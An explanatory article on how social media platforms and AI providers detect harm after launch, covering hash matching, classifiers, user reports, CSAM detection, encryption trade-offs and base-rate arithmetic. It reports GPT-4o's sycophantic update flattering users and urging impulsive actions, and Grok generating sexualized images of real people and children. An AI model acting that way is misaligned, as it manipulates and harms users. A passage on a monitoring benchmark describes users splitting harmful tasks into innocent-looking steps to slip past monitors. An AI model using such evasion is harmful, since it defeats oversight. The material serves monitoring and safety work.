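# Monitoring Social Media and AI Products for Harm After Launch

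## What monitoring after launch means and how it differs from review before launch

Social media platforms and AI chatbots reach hundreds of millions of people, and no company can predict everything people will do with such a product or how it will affect them. Companies therefore look for harm both before and after launch. Pre-launch review is the testing and risk assessment done before the public can use a product or feature, and it can delay or stop the launch. Post-launch monitoring is any measurement or observation of a product in real use that is meant to reveal harm.

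Platforms and AI providers both do this monitoring. A platform is a service, such as Facebook, TikTok or X, where users publish content that other users see. An AI provider offers an AI model to the public as a chatbot, an image generator or a service for developers. At both, the teams that write usage rules, detect violations and act on them are called trust and safety teams.

Other industries routinely monitor products after release. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, tracks the effects of drugs across the population and can add a warning label or take a drug off the market. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives this example and adds that incident reporting in healthcare works best when a standard corrective action follows the report.

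### What counts as monitoring, and as review

The vocabulary is less settled for AI. In March 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, offered definitions in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines the post-deployment period as the time after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as "any type of measurement", continuous or not. To see what people monitor, Rao, Keller and colleagues held three workshops with more than 250 participants and reviewed 87 papers, then sorted the results into six categories.

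| Category | What it measures | Bearing on harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Indirect: a model that gets worse may mislead someone |
| Operational | Whether the service runs steadily across its infrastructure | Slight |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Direct: flattery, manipulative design, risky conversations |
| Security | Openness to attack and misuse | Direct, where the misuse has a victim |
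| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | Direct, where the rule protects people |
| Large-scale impacts | Effects that spread widely through society | Direct, though perhaps invisible in any single case |

Rao and colleagues sort the categories by what engineers measure and acknowledge that they overlap, so filling in the last column took some judgment. By that judgment, four of the six categories concern harm to people. Human factors, the category closest to everyday conversation with a chatbot, may also be the least studied. It made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign of neglect.

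The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines a post-market monitoring system as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems, in order to identify any need for corrective or preventive action (European Commission, *Article 3*). This fits the purpose of monitoring better than NIST's definition, which covers only measurement and can be met even if nobody reviews the results.

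Review before launch has a similar gap between measuring and acting. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks that a new ChatGPT model went through that spring: automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, hands-on trials by experienced staff ("vibe checks"), safety evaluations, and finally a trial with a small number of users. The most advanced models also faced red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. Only some of these checks could block a launch. The blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (invented facts) more to track progress, which is closer to measurement than to review.

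Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms in Europe to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and also before they deploy any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

Products also launch repeatedly. In the year after GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to it. "Before launch" and "after launch" therefore describe each change to a product, and on the same day a product can have one update awaiting launch and another already in use.

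### Three kinds of harm

A harmful output is something damaging that the product itself says or shows, and it can occur without any bad intent from the user. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI, the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

A harmful use begins with a person who wants to hurt or cheat someone and uses the product to do it. In February 2026 OpenAI announced bans on accounts used for cybercrimes by people posing as a dating agency, law firms and US officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). A single answer in such a case may be innocent, such as a polite letter on a law firm's behalf, because the damage happens elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that these actors typically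 combine AI with websites and social media accounts.

A harmful pattern builds up through use, even when every item in it would pass inspection alone. In November 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued preliminary findings that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced a "rabbit hole effect" in its main feed. The feed recommends videos similar to those a user has already responded to, and the repetition may build sequences about sadness, isolation or body image, although one sad video breaks no rule (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). The Commission has not reached a final decision. TikTok rejected an earlier set of findings, from February 2026, about its infinite scroll, which a spokesperson called "a categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive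 Design' a Systemic Risk*).

Real cases can belong to more than one kind. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people, and it produced sexualized images, some of them of children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The users supplied the intent, and the company's product made the images. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The distinction between kinds is still useful because they call for different remedies, such as banning a determined fraudster's account or retraining a model that flatters everybody.

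### Public posts and private chats

Anyone who sees a social media post can report it, and a journalist or researcher can come across it too. A chatbot conversation usually has only one human participant, who is unlikely to report themselves if they are planning to hurt someone. If the chatbot is harming them, they may not notice, or may enjoy the conversation. Often the company is the only other party that could know.

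Moderation of generative AI tools must cover both users' instructions and the tools' responses, whereas message boards check what users upload, according to the University of Chicago's account of a study of 14 popular AI tools. The study found that few of the tools' policies explain how to report a problem or appeal a decision, and that moderation by users has a far smaller role in them than in older online communities.

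*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025), however, argues that moderation is probably much more effective for generative AI than for social media, because one company controls both the making of the content and the rules applied to it. AI providers also have more legal reason to moderate, since US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and it is unclear whether that protection covers a model's output. The argument about control seems right for harms that a provider already has in mind, because it can train a model to refuse, while a platform can't stop a user from composing a post. The argument is weaker for harms the provider has not recognized. For example, OpenAI controlled every part of GPT-4o but still released a sycophantic version of it.

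Looking more closely at chats raises privacy concerns. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Hiniker, Weber, Wolfe and colleagues surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, and 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The conversations ranked above emails and social media posts in sensitivity, yet almost half of the users had talked to ChatGPT about health. Stein and colleagues see two ways to study such data. Users can consent to donate their conversations, or analysts can work with anonymized records.

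The company that made a model is sometimes poorly placed to monitor its use. OpenAI develops, hosts and runs ChatGPT, but learners using the language product that Duolingo built on GPT-4 deal with Duolingo. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it privately. One participant in the NIST workshops described such models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

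The contrast between public posts and private chats has exceptions. Direct messages on a platform are also private, and many of Grok's images circulated publicly on X. TikTok's feed mixes the two, since each video is public but no one else sees the sequence shown to a particular teenager.

### How the work moved from platforms to AI companies

Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a team dedicated to dealing with abuse, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the field's professional association, TSPA. Owners of early websites deleted comments and blocked troublemakers as they saw fit. The auction site eBay was an early adopter of the phrase "trust and safety". TSPA's *Introduction to Trust & Safety* explains that at eBay, trust meant users' trust in each other and in the company, and safety meant keeping users safe. When social media greatly increased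 the amount of content, companies responded with policy teams, specialist units for particular abuses, automated detection, and ways for users and outside groups to flag content.

TSPA presents this growth mainly as an answer to abuse and public scrutiny, though it also mentions reputation and profit. Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to “Trust and Safety”*, puts the commercial motive first, though both accounts can be true of the same team. Guarna studies eBay between 1995 and 2007 and argues that central control of users emerged to bring the site into line with corporate pressures as it grew from a startup into a public company.

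AI providers hired people from platform moderation and borrowed its methods. According to the host's introduction to his talk *Moderating AI and moderating with AI*, Dave Willner was on Facebook's original team of moderators, helped write its earliest content policies, and later headed trust and safety at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes methods familiar to platform moderators: classifiers (programs that score content for likely harm), user reports, human review, warnings, bans and appeals.

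### From signal to lesson

Whatever the product, finding and correcting harm takes six steps.

1. **Signal:** something suggests harm, such as a classifier's score, a complaint or a shift in usage.
2. **Flag:** a program or a person marks an item or account as needing a decision.
3. **Review:** somebody examines it in context.
4. **Decision:** the company dismisses the case, passes it to someone with more expertise, or acts.
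5. **Correction:** the company removes the content, bans the account, alerts the authorities or repairs the product.
6. **Lesson:** what the company learned changes its rules, its detection or the tests for the next release.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company responds when a user may be planning violence. Automated systems flag a conversation, and trained staff read it together with the surrounding messages. They can dismiss it, send it for deeper investigation or ban the user, who may appeal. If the risk to others looks imminent and credible, the company notifies the police. It then uses what it has seen to adjust its models, detection methods and criteria. This is the company's own account, and it doesn't include figures for how many conversations reach each step.

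The same steps can apply to a whole product. OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o on Friday, April 25, 2025. Staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday they concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. As the sixth step, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch process.

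Monitoring can fail at any step, from reporting a harm to acting on it. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues describe asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (December 3, 2026) alleges failures at both ends of this process. In the Commission's preliminary view, Facebook and Instagram users lacked adequate tools for reporting scam advertisements, and Meta failed to learn from experience although the risk stayed largely unchanged through four annual assessments. Meta may inspect the file and reply before any final decision.

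### Borderline cases

An A/B test shows a new version of a product to some users and the old version to others, then compares the results. NIST's wording places this test after deployment, since the new version is in partial operation, but OpenAI counts it as part of review before deployment. Under the European Union's AI Act, testing a system in real-world conditions does not count as placing it on the market if the test meets certain conditions, but the Act denies such tests the exemption it gives to other testing before a system reaches the market.

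An A/B test is best treated as both review before launch and monitoring after it. The people in the test are already using the product, and any harm they suffer is real, but the company has yet to decide whether to launch it for everyone else. Some review therefore has to come before the test, and OpenAI did run its safety checks first. The test also has to measure more than whether people like the product, or it is only market research. OpenAI's test looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the company later admitted that these lacked the right signals for sycophancy.

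A limited beta works in much the same way, except that its users have chosen to take part. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI planned an opt-in "alpha" phase of this sort for some releases. A beta that anyone can join is a launch, and even a limited one counts as review only while someone can still stop the wider release.

A safety test repeated after release counts as monitoring under NIST's definition because of when it takes place. But if staff only put the same artificial questions to the model again, they learn whether the model has changed and very little about what users are encountering. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more informative test. Before a release, the company takes recent conversations without identifying details, deletes the old model's last reply, has the new model write another, and counts the undesirable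 replies to forecast how often they will occur. After the release, it makes the same count on real traffic. The forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be off by enough to give 15 or about 7. The method does not work for behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. The count before release is review, even though it uses conversations with the previous model, while the count after release is monitoring and also shows how accurate the review was.

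## How harmful posts and messages are found

Most detection starts with a single item, such as a post, an image or one message to a chatbot. A company can compare the item with material it already knows to be harmful, have a program estimate how likely a new item is to be harmful, or wait for a person to report it. Large companies use all three methods because each misses items that another would catch.

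### Matching against known material

People share the same images of child sexual abuse again and again, and hash matching finds the copies. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file to identify it. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*, a company needs a hashing program and a list of hashes of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Such lists come from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the nonprofit that runs the US reporting hotline, and from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. The company compares only the codes, so it doesn't need to hold the images.

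An ordinary cryptographic hash would be easy to evade, since changing one pixel changes the whole code. Perceptual hashing gives similar codes to images that look alike. Meta's PDQ, one of the programs on OpenAI's list, works roughly like this:

1. The program reduces the image to a 64-by-64 grid of brightness values, which discards color and fine detail.
2. It rewrites the grid as a sum of wave patterns and keeps the strengths of 256 coarse ones.
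3. It writes a 1 for each strength above the median and a 0 for each of the rest, which produces a code of 256 bits.
4. It counts the positions at which this code differs from each code on the list. This count is the Hamming distance.

The hashes of two unrelated images differ in about 128 of their 256 positions, as expected by chance. The hash of a resized or compressed copy usually differs from the original's in only a few. Meta suggests treating two images as a match if their hashes differ in 31 or fewer positions. Heavy cropping can push a copy past that limit, and raising the limit to catch it would produce more false matches.

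A new photograph is not a copy of a known image, so no code (hash) on the list will be close to its own. ROOST, a nonprofit that builds free safety software, names sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and generative AI among the sources of new material in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). Once a reviewer has confirmed a new image, its hash can go on a list so that later copies are easy to find, but this doesn't help find the first upload.

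Blocklists apply the same idea to words and web addresses. They run quickly and need little computing power, and a service can use one to refuse a search before it returns anything. But they miss new spellings that offenders invent, and they can wrongly flag a news report or a survivor's account of abuse that contains a listed word.

### Classifiers and written policies

A classifier can assess an item that nobody has seen before. Its developers collect examples that people have labeled harmful or harmless and train the program until its scores separate the two groups. The company then picks a threshold and flags every item that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones.

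OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that scores content from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war movie scores above 0.8 for violence. The frame does show violence, but whether that is acceptable depends on the service. The model can also flag a chatbot's refusal if the refusal discusses the harmful subject. OpenAI therefore advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies rather than block content automatically.

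A score of zero can mean that the model did not check the content for that category. Seven of the 13 categories work only on text, so an image sent without text gets a zero for harassment whatever it shows. The model does not accept audio. OpenAI also updates the model from time to time, and a threshold that worked well with the old version may need adjusting for the new one.

Adding a category to a classifier usually means labeling more examples and retraining it. A company can avoid this work by giving a language model a written policy along with the post or message. The model reasons about whether the content breaks the policy, and staff can change the policy by editing its text.

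OpenAI's technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model built for this purpose, gives results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful items that the program flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation test and 79.9% on ToxicChat, another public test set. The larger version did no better, with 82.9% and 79.3%. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which works by reading a policy and can be slow and expensive to run. It therefore makes sense to run a fast classifier on everything and use the language model only for doubtful items or for new rules with few labeled examples.

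### The path of a post and the path of a message

When someone uploads a photograph with a caption to a large social media platform, the platform typically checks the post before other users see it. It compares the image's hash with its lists while classifiers score the image and the caption. If the image matches known CSAM, the platform blocks the post. In other categories, it may automatically remove a post with a very high score, and may send one with a middling score to a reviewer or keep it out of recommendations. Most posts pass these checks and appear within seconds.

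After a post is published, the platform has evidence that did not exist at upload, such as comments, user reports and how fast the post is spreading. TikTok, for example, sends videos for further review when they become popular or users report them. The platform stores posts for as long as they stay up, so it can rescan old ones when a hash list grows or a classifier improves. It also keeps records of its decisions, which it needs for appeals.

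According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated tools check both the messages and files that users send to ChatGPT and the model's replies. If the tools find a problem, OpenAI typically warns the user or blocks the model from responding. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat, and in a few egregious cases it bans the account.

Detecting a sensitive message can also change which model answers it. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sent sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to models that OpenAI considered better suited to reply.

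Checking a reply before the user sees it is difficult because chatbots usually display text as the model produces it. In OpenAI's service for developers, the moderation scores for such a reply arrive only once the reply is complete. A developer can hold the text back until then and make the user wait, or show it immediately and risk the user seeing harmful text before the scores arrive.

According to OpenAI's EU transparency report for 2024, an automated system tracks each account's violations over time and sends warnings, and users can lose access for repeated misuse. OpenAI also employs investigators who look for particular abuses, such as fraud, without waiting for a complaint.

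ChatGPT keeps ordinary conversations in the user's history until the user deletes them. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs may hold content from developers' traffic for up to 30 days by default, according to a reply summarizing the company's documentation in the forum thread *For how long does OpenAI Vision API stores processed images?*

### Reports from people

People can report harms that no one has trained a classifier to find. ChatGPT users can report a reply or a shared conversation in the product, and OpenAI has a separate web form for reporting illegal content under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA).

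A reporting form is of little use if reports are ignored. In a 2025 test described in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers used the account of a 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful answers from ChatGPT. Two weeks later they had received one response, which didn't identify the report it was answering. Twenty reports from one account is a small sample, and OpenAI's staff may have read reports they didn't answer. Even so, users who hear nothing back have little reason to report again.

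Auditors found a similar weakness at companies subject to the DSA's audits. The act requires these companies to tell people promptly what they decided about a notice and how to challenge the decision. In KPMG's comparison of the 2024/25 audit reports, auditors gave a negative opinion on this duty in 43% of the reports, more than for any other duty.

Article 22 of the DSA requires platforms to give priority to notices of illegal content from "trusted flaggers", though platforms still decide for themselves whether the content is illegal. A national regulator can give this status to an organization that has expertise in a kind of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and submits careful notices. Trusted flaggers must publish reports on their notices, and the regulator can withdraw the status from one that keeps sending poor notices. Companies can make similar arrangements voluntarily,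 and OpenAI suggests that developers do so with hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

Authorities in EU countries can also order a company to act against illegal content or hand over information. OpenAI received no such orders in 2025, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The European Commission more often starts by asking about a whole service. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information under the Digital Services Act, 15 of which led to investigations.

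Journalists and researchers tend to find harms that involve many posts or accounts. In June 2023, The Wall Street Journal, working with academic researchers, reported that Instagram's recommendations were connecting accounts that advertised child abuse material. Instagram had automated detection at the time, but its search and recommendation systems still helped offenders find each other. Meta responded by setting up a task force and blocking thousands of hashtags.

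### How much automation finds

Automated systems remove most of the content that large platforms take down. In its enforcement report for the second quarter of 2025, TikTok said it had removed about 189 million videos and had found 99.1% of them before anyone reported them. Automated systems removed about 164 million of those videos. Their share is lower than 99.1% partly because TikTok's staff also find videos that no user has reported.

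The share of violations a company finds before users report them depends heavily on the kind of harm. In the third quarter of 2020, Facebook found about 95% of the hate speech it acted on this way, but only about a quarter of the bullying and harassment. A slur is often recognizable from the words alone, but bullying is harder to recognize without context because a remark that humiliates one person may be a joke between friends. The share also depends on company policy. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would wait for a user's report before acting on less severe violations, which alters the share even if people behave the same way.

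These percentages also leave out everything the company failed to find or chose not to act on. If a platform has 1,000 harmful posts, and the company removes 99 that its programs found and one that a user reported, it can truthfully say that it found 99% of the removed posts itself, although 900 remain online. Ignoring the user's report would raise the figure to 100%.

OpenAI's EU reporting separates notices from "own-initiative" moderation, but dividing the own-initiative actions by the notices would not show how much harm automation found. Own-initiative means only that no notice or official order came first, so it covers the work of human investigators as well as programs. If OpenAI removes one item and closes the account behind it, it counts two actions, and it counts warnings as suspensions of service. It sorts notices by the category the reporter chose, even when its reviewers later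 settle on another. Automation's share is likely to be high anyway, since chats are private.

### Child sexual abuse material as a worked example

When a user uploads an image or video to one of OpenAI's consumer services, OpenAI compares the file with hashes of known child sexual abuse material and runs a classifier to find new material. If the classifier flags the file, OpenAI temporarily removes it and a human moderator reviews it. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), human experts look only at content that a classifier has flagged. If they confirm the abuse, OpenAI reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) and bans the account. Some users upload an abuse image and ask the model to describe it. Written requests for abuse material can also lead to a report. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports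 to NCMEC for the first half of 2026.

Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* describes two ways to build a classifier for new images of child abuse. Developers can train it on real abuse material, which few organizations can legally hold, or combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The combination avoids the legal problem but can miss abuse when the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit.

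On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a new classifier that it had trained and tested on real case material with NCMEC's help. OpenAI offers it free to organizations that can review flagged images and report them. The classifier estimates whether an image shows abuse and, separately, whether it may be AI-generated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that, among images users upload, the new tool would flag 48% fewer than the old one while finding about the same number of abusive images. Each flag would therefore be nearly twice as likely to be correct.

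Three early partners reported results, but they measured different things. At fal, which hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. The video company invideo AI banned a user in one of every four flagged cases. SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. The fal figure measures precision, the SafetyKit figure measures recall, and the invideo AI figure depends partly on how readily the company bans people.

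OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it performs. ROOST calls it the first for a CSAM classifier. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out a large racial gap in its figures. The main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figures, because without model cards nobody can tell whether competing tools do better. The classifier is also weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

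A detection tool may perform differently on a platform's own traffic than on the test set, partly because abusive images are much rarer in that traffic. Outsiders cannot easily check its performance on either, since possessing the test images is a crime in most countries. US law also prevents OpenAI from using child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even simulated material, to probe its own models for weaknesses.

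Alongside the tool, OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who try to find abuse material. The company deletes the flagged conversation, pauses the account for 24 hours and directs the person to specialist help. If the person keeps trying, the company may close the account or report them to the authorities.

### What companies cannot scan

End-to-end encryption prevents a company from scanning messages on its servers. The sender's device encrypts each message with keys that only the participants' devices hold, so the server carries scrambled data that matches no hash. WhatsApp and Signal work this way, and Meta began making end-to-end encryption the default for personal chats on Messenger in December 2023. WhatsApp can still examine profile photos and patterns of contact between accounts. A participant can also report a chat, which sends readable copies of recent messages to WhatsApp.

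Privacy advocates want to leave encrypted messages unscanned because encryption protects journalists' sources, people hiding from violent partners and anyone whose messages a thief or a government might want to read. They also object to client-side scanning, in which the phone checks an image against a hash list before sending it. Apple announced a version for its iCloud photo storage in August 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and other security researchers argued that client-side scanning would amount to searching everyone's devices without suspicion, that governments could press for other material to be added to the list, and that offenders could evade it.

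Mistakes can also be serious for the person accused. In 2022, The New York Times described a father who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google closed the father's accounts and reported him, and didn't restore the accounts after the police cleared him.

Child-safety groups reply that encryption also protects abusers, and that children suffer again each time someone views images of their abuse, even in a private chat. User reports are a poor substitute for scanning when the victim is very young or frightened, or when everyone in the chat wants the images. In 2022, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical officials in British intelligence, wrote that they saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations.

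NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. It attributed the fall partly to encryption and a new option for companies to bundle related reports. ROOST cautions that such figures reflect how much abuse is detected and reported, not how much occurs, so the drop doesn't show how much abuse companies missed.

The argument about mistakes is stronger against classifiers than against hash matching. The father's photograph was new, so it would not have been on a list of known abuse images. But the question of who controls the list applies fully to hash matching, and neither side has a technical answer to it. A phone can compare hashes without its owner being able to tell what they represent.

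Some business customers, such as a hospital or a law firm, may not want an AI provider to store confidential material, because stored data can leak or be subject to a court order. Under zero data retention, the provider can still check a request while processing it, but it keeps no content to examine later or compare with other requests. OpenAI makes an exception for suspected abuse images, which it keeps for review and reporting, according to *Our commitment to zero data retention*. OpenAI must approve customers for zero data retention, and they become responsible for making sure their users follow its rules.

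AI companies disagreed in 2026 about how much customer data they needed to keep. Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing in August. This system is supposed to detect misuse across related requests and send the company only a narrow safety signal. If it works as OpenAI describes, customers could keep zero retention while the company looks for such patterns.

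A company can't monitor a model that runs on a user's own computer. This gives users strong privacy, and open weights also help outside researchers study models. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making CSAM with AI. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" harmful abilities before release, but users can reverse this with further training on fewer than 100 examples. Some evidence suggests that removing harmful material from the original training data holds up better. After release, detection has to wait until someone uploads or shares an image on a service that scans for CSAM.

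## Rare harms, false alarms and how much harm gets through

When a harm is rare, most of a classifier's flags can be wrong even if it seldom makes a mistake, because a tiny fraction of harmless users can outnumber everyone the company is looking for. The company then has to choose between reviewing many false alarms and missing more real cases.

### How to measure errors

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a classifier wrongly flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it fails to flag, so it equals 100% minus recall. Precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, depends on both rates and also on the base rate, which is how common the harm is among the items the classifier checks:

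precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The numerator is the share of all items the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags by mistake. Prevalence is the share of all views, messages or users that involve a given harm. Companies estimate it from a sample.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares detecting rare harms to testing for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. When a disease is that rare, even a very accurate test can give more false positives than true positives.

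### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion weekly users, and 10,000 of them are planning violence. (All the numbers here are invented.) A classifier catches 90% of the people planning violence and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 9,000 people correctly and about 1 million by mistake, so reviewers see about 111 wrongly flagged people for each person planning violence.

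If each reviewer handles 500 cases a week, the company needs about 2,000 reviewers for this one harm. To make half of the flags correct without missing more people, it would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 111,000 harmless users.

The company could instead add a second filter, such as a language model that reads each flagged conversation in full. Suppose this filter keeps 90% of the true cases and only 1% of the false ones.

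| | Classifier alone | With the second filter |
|---|---|---|
| People planning violence among those flagged | 9,000 | 8,100 |
| Harmless people among those flagged | about 1,000,000 | about 10,000 |
| Total cases to review | about 1,009,000 | about 18,100 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 45% |
| Reviewers needed | about 2,000 | 37 |
| People planning violence whom the system misses | 1,000 | 1,900 |

The second filter makes the work manageable, but it nearly doubles the number of dangerous people the company misses.

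This calculation assumes that a mistake by one filter doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Real filters tend to make mistakes on the same cases. For example, a novelist's conversation about weapons and victims might set off a false alarm in both. If the second filter kept 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, about 108,000 cases would remain, enough work for more than 200 reviewers. The overlap would help with true cases, because both filters can easily catch someone who openly describes a plan. The example therefore probably underestimates the reviewers' work and overestimates the number of extra misses.

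How much precision a company needs depends on what it does after flagging someone. Showing a helpline number to 111 people who don't need it does little damage, but banning them or reporting them to the police could do a lot.

### Test scores and refused requests

A classifier's F1 score depends heavily on how common the harm is. On a test set where half the cases were harmful, the classifier in the example would score about 95%. Among the billion users, it would score below 2% with the same recall and false alarm rate.

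For this reason, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) does not use F1. The benchmark tests monitors, which are AI systems that watch for misuse of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email). It allows each monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts and measures how many harmful ones the monitor catches. This is a reasonable way to compare monitors, but a 10% false alarm rate would be far too high for the chatbot in the example, because it would flag about 100 million harmless users a week.

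The benchmark has about 6,200 artificial transcripts. In some, a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of these within the 10% limit. Pramod and colleagues also wrote 1,644 "refusal twins", which follow a harmful transcript up to a certain point and then have the agent refuse. In one group, the agent refused at the point where it would have taken its first harmful step. With most of the AI models tested as monitors, designs meant to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of this group. One design that read the whole conversation typically rated the refusal itself between 8.0 and 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion.

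Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing harmful. They warn that a company using such monitors would interrupt many users, or send them to human review, when its model was about to decline their requests anyway. That is a real drawback if the monitor's job is to stop harmful actions. But a company looking for people who plan violence has reason to flag a request even if the model refuses it, since the person may still carry out the plan. A company therefore has to decide whether it is looking for harmful requests or harmful actions before it can measure false alarms. The percentages may differ for real users, because a single AI model wrote the agent's side of every transcript.

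### Estimating how much harm people see

A company can't learn what its classifiers miss by looking only at what they flag, but it can hand-label a random sample of everything people see. Meta's *Prevalence* describes how the company does this for Facebook and Instagram. Staff sample views of content, decide whether the content in each view violates a policy, and estimate the share of all views that went to violating content. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of violating content.

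Meta samples views because a harmful post may reach nobody or millions of people. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Facebook gave the example of hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes, which it considered far worse than a post seen 10 times in 30 minutes. YouTube's violative view rate works similarly but excludes spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* reported a rate of 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020, more than 70% below the same quarter of 2017.

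Rare harms require very large samples. For a simple random sample, the number of views needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the prevalence, e is the margin of error on each side, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. To estimate a prevalence of 0.19% to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would have to label about 730,000 views. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. If reviewers found no violations in a random sample of 10,000 views, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000.

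Companies can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where violations are likely and correcting for it afterward. Meta does this for some violations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a classifier's scores to choose what to sample. If a suspicious image is ten times as likely to enter the sample, it counts for a tenth as much in the estimate. The scores therefore affect the estimate's precision but don't bias it. In three policy areas, this method made violations 6 to 11 times as common in the sample, so Pinterest learned more from the same number of labels.

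Pinterest has a language model label the sample, and staff check some of its decisions. Even a few wrong labels matter when violations are rare. Suppose 0.10% of views truly break a rule, and the labeler catches 90% of those but also mislabels 0.1% of harmless views. The measured prevalence would be about 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure. A standard correction is

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false alarm rate) / (recall − false alarm rate)

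This works only if the company knows the labeler's error rates accurately. Dobi and colleagues say Pinterest prefers to leave its main figure uncorrected and watch for changes in those rates.

### Removal counts and the limits of prevalence

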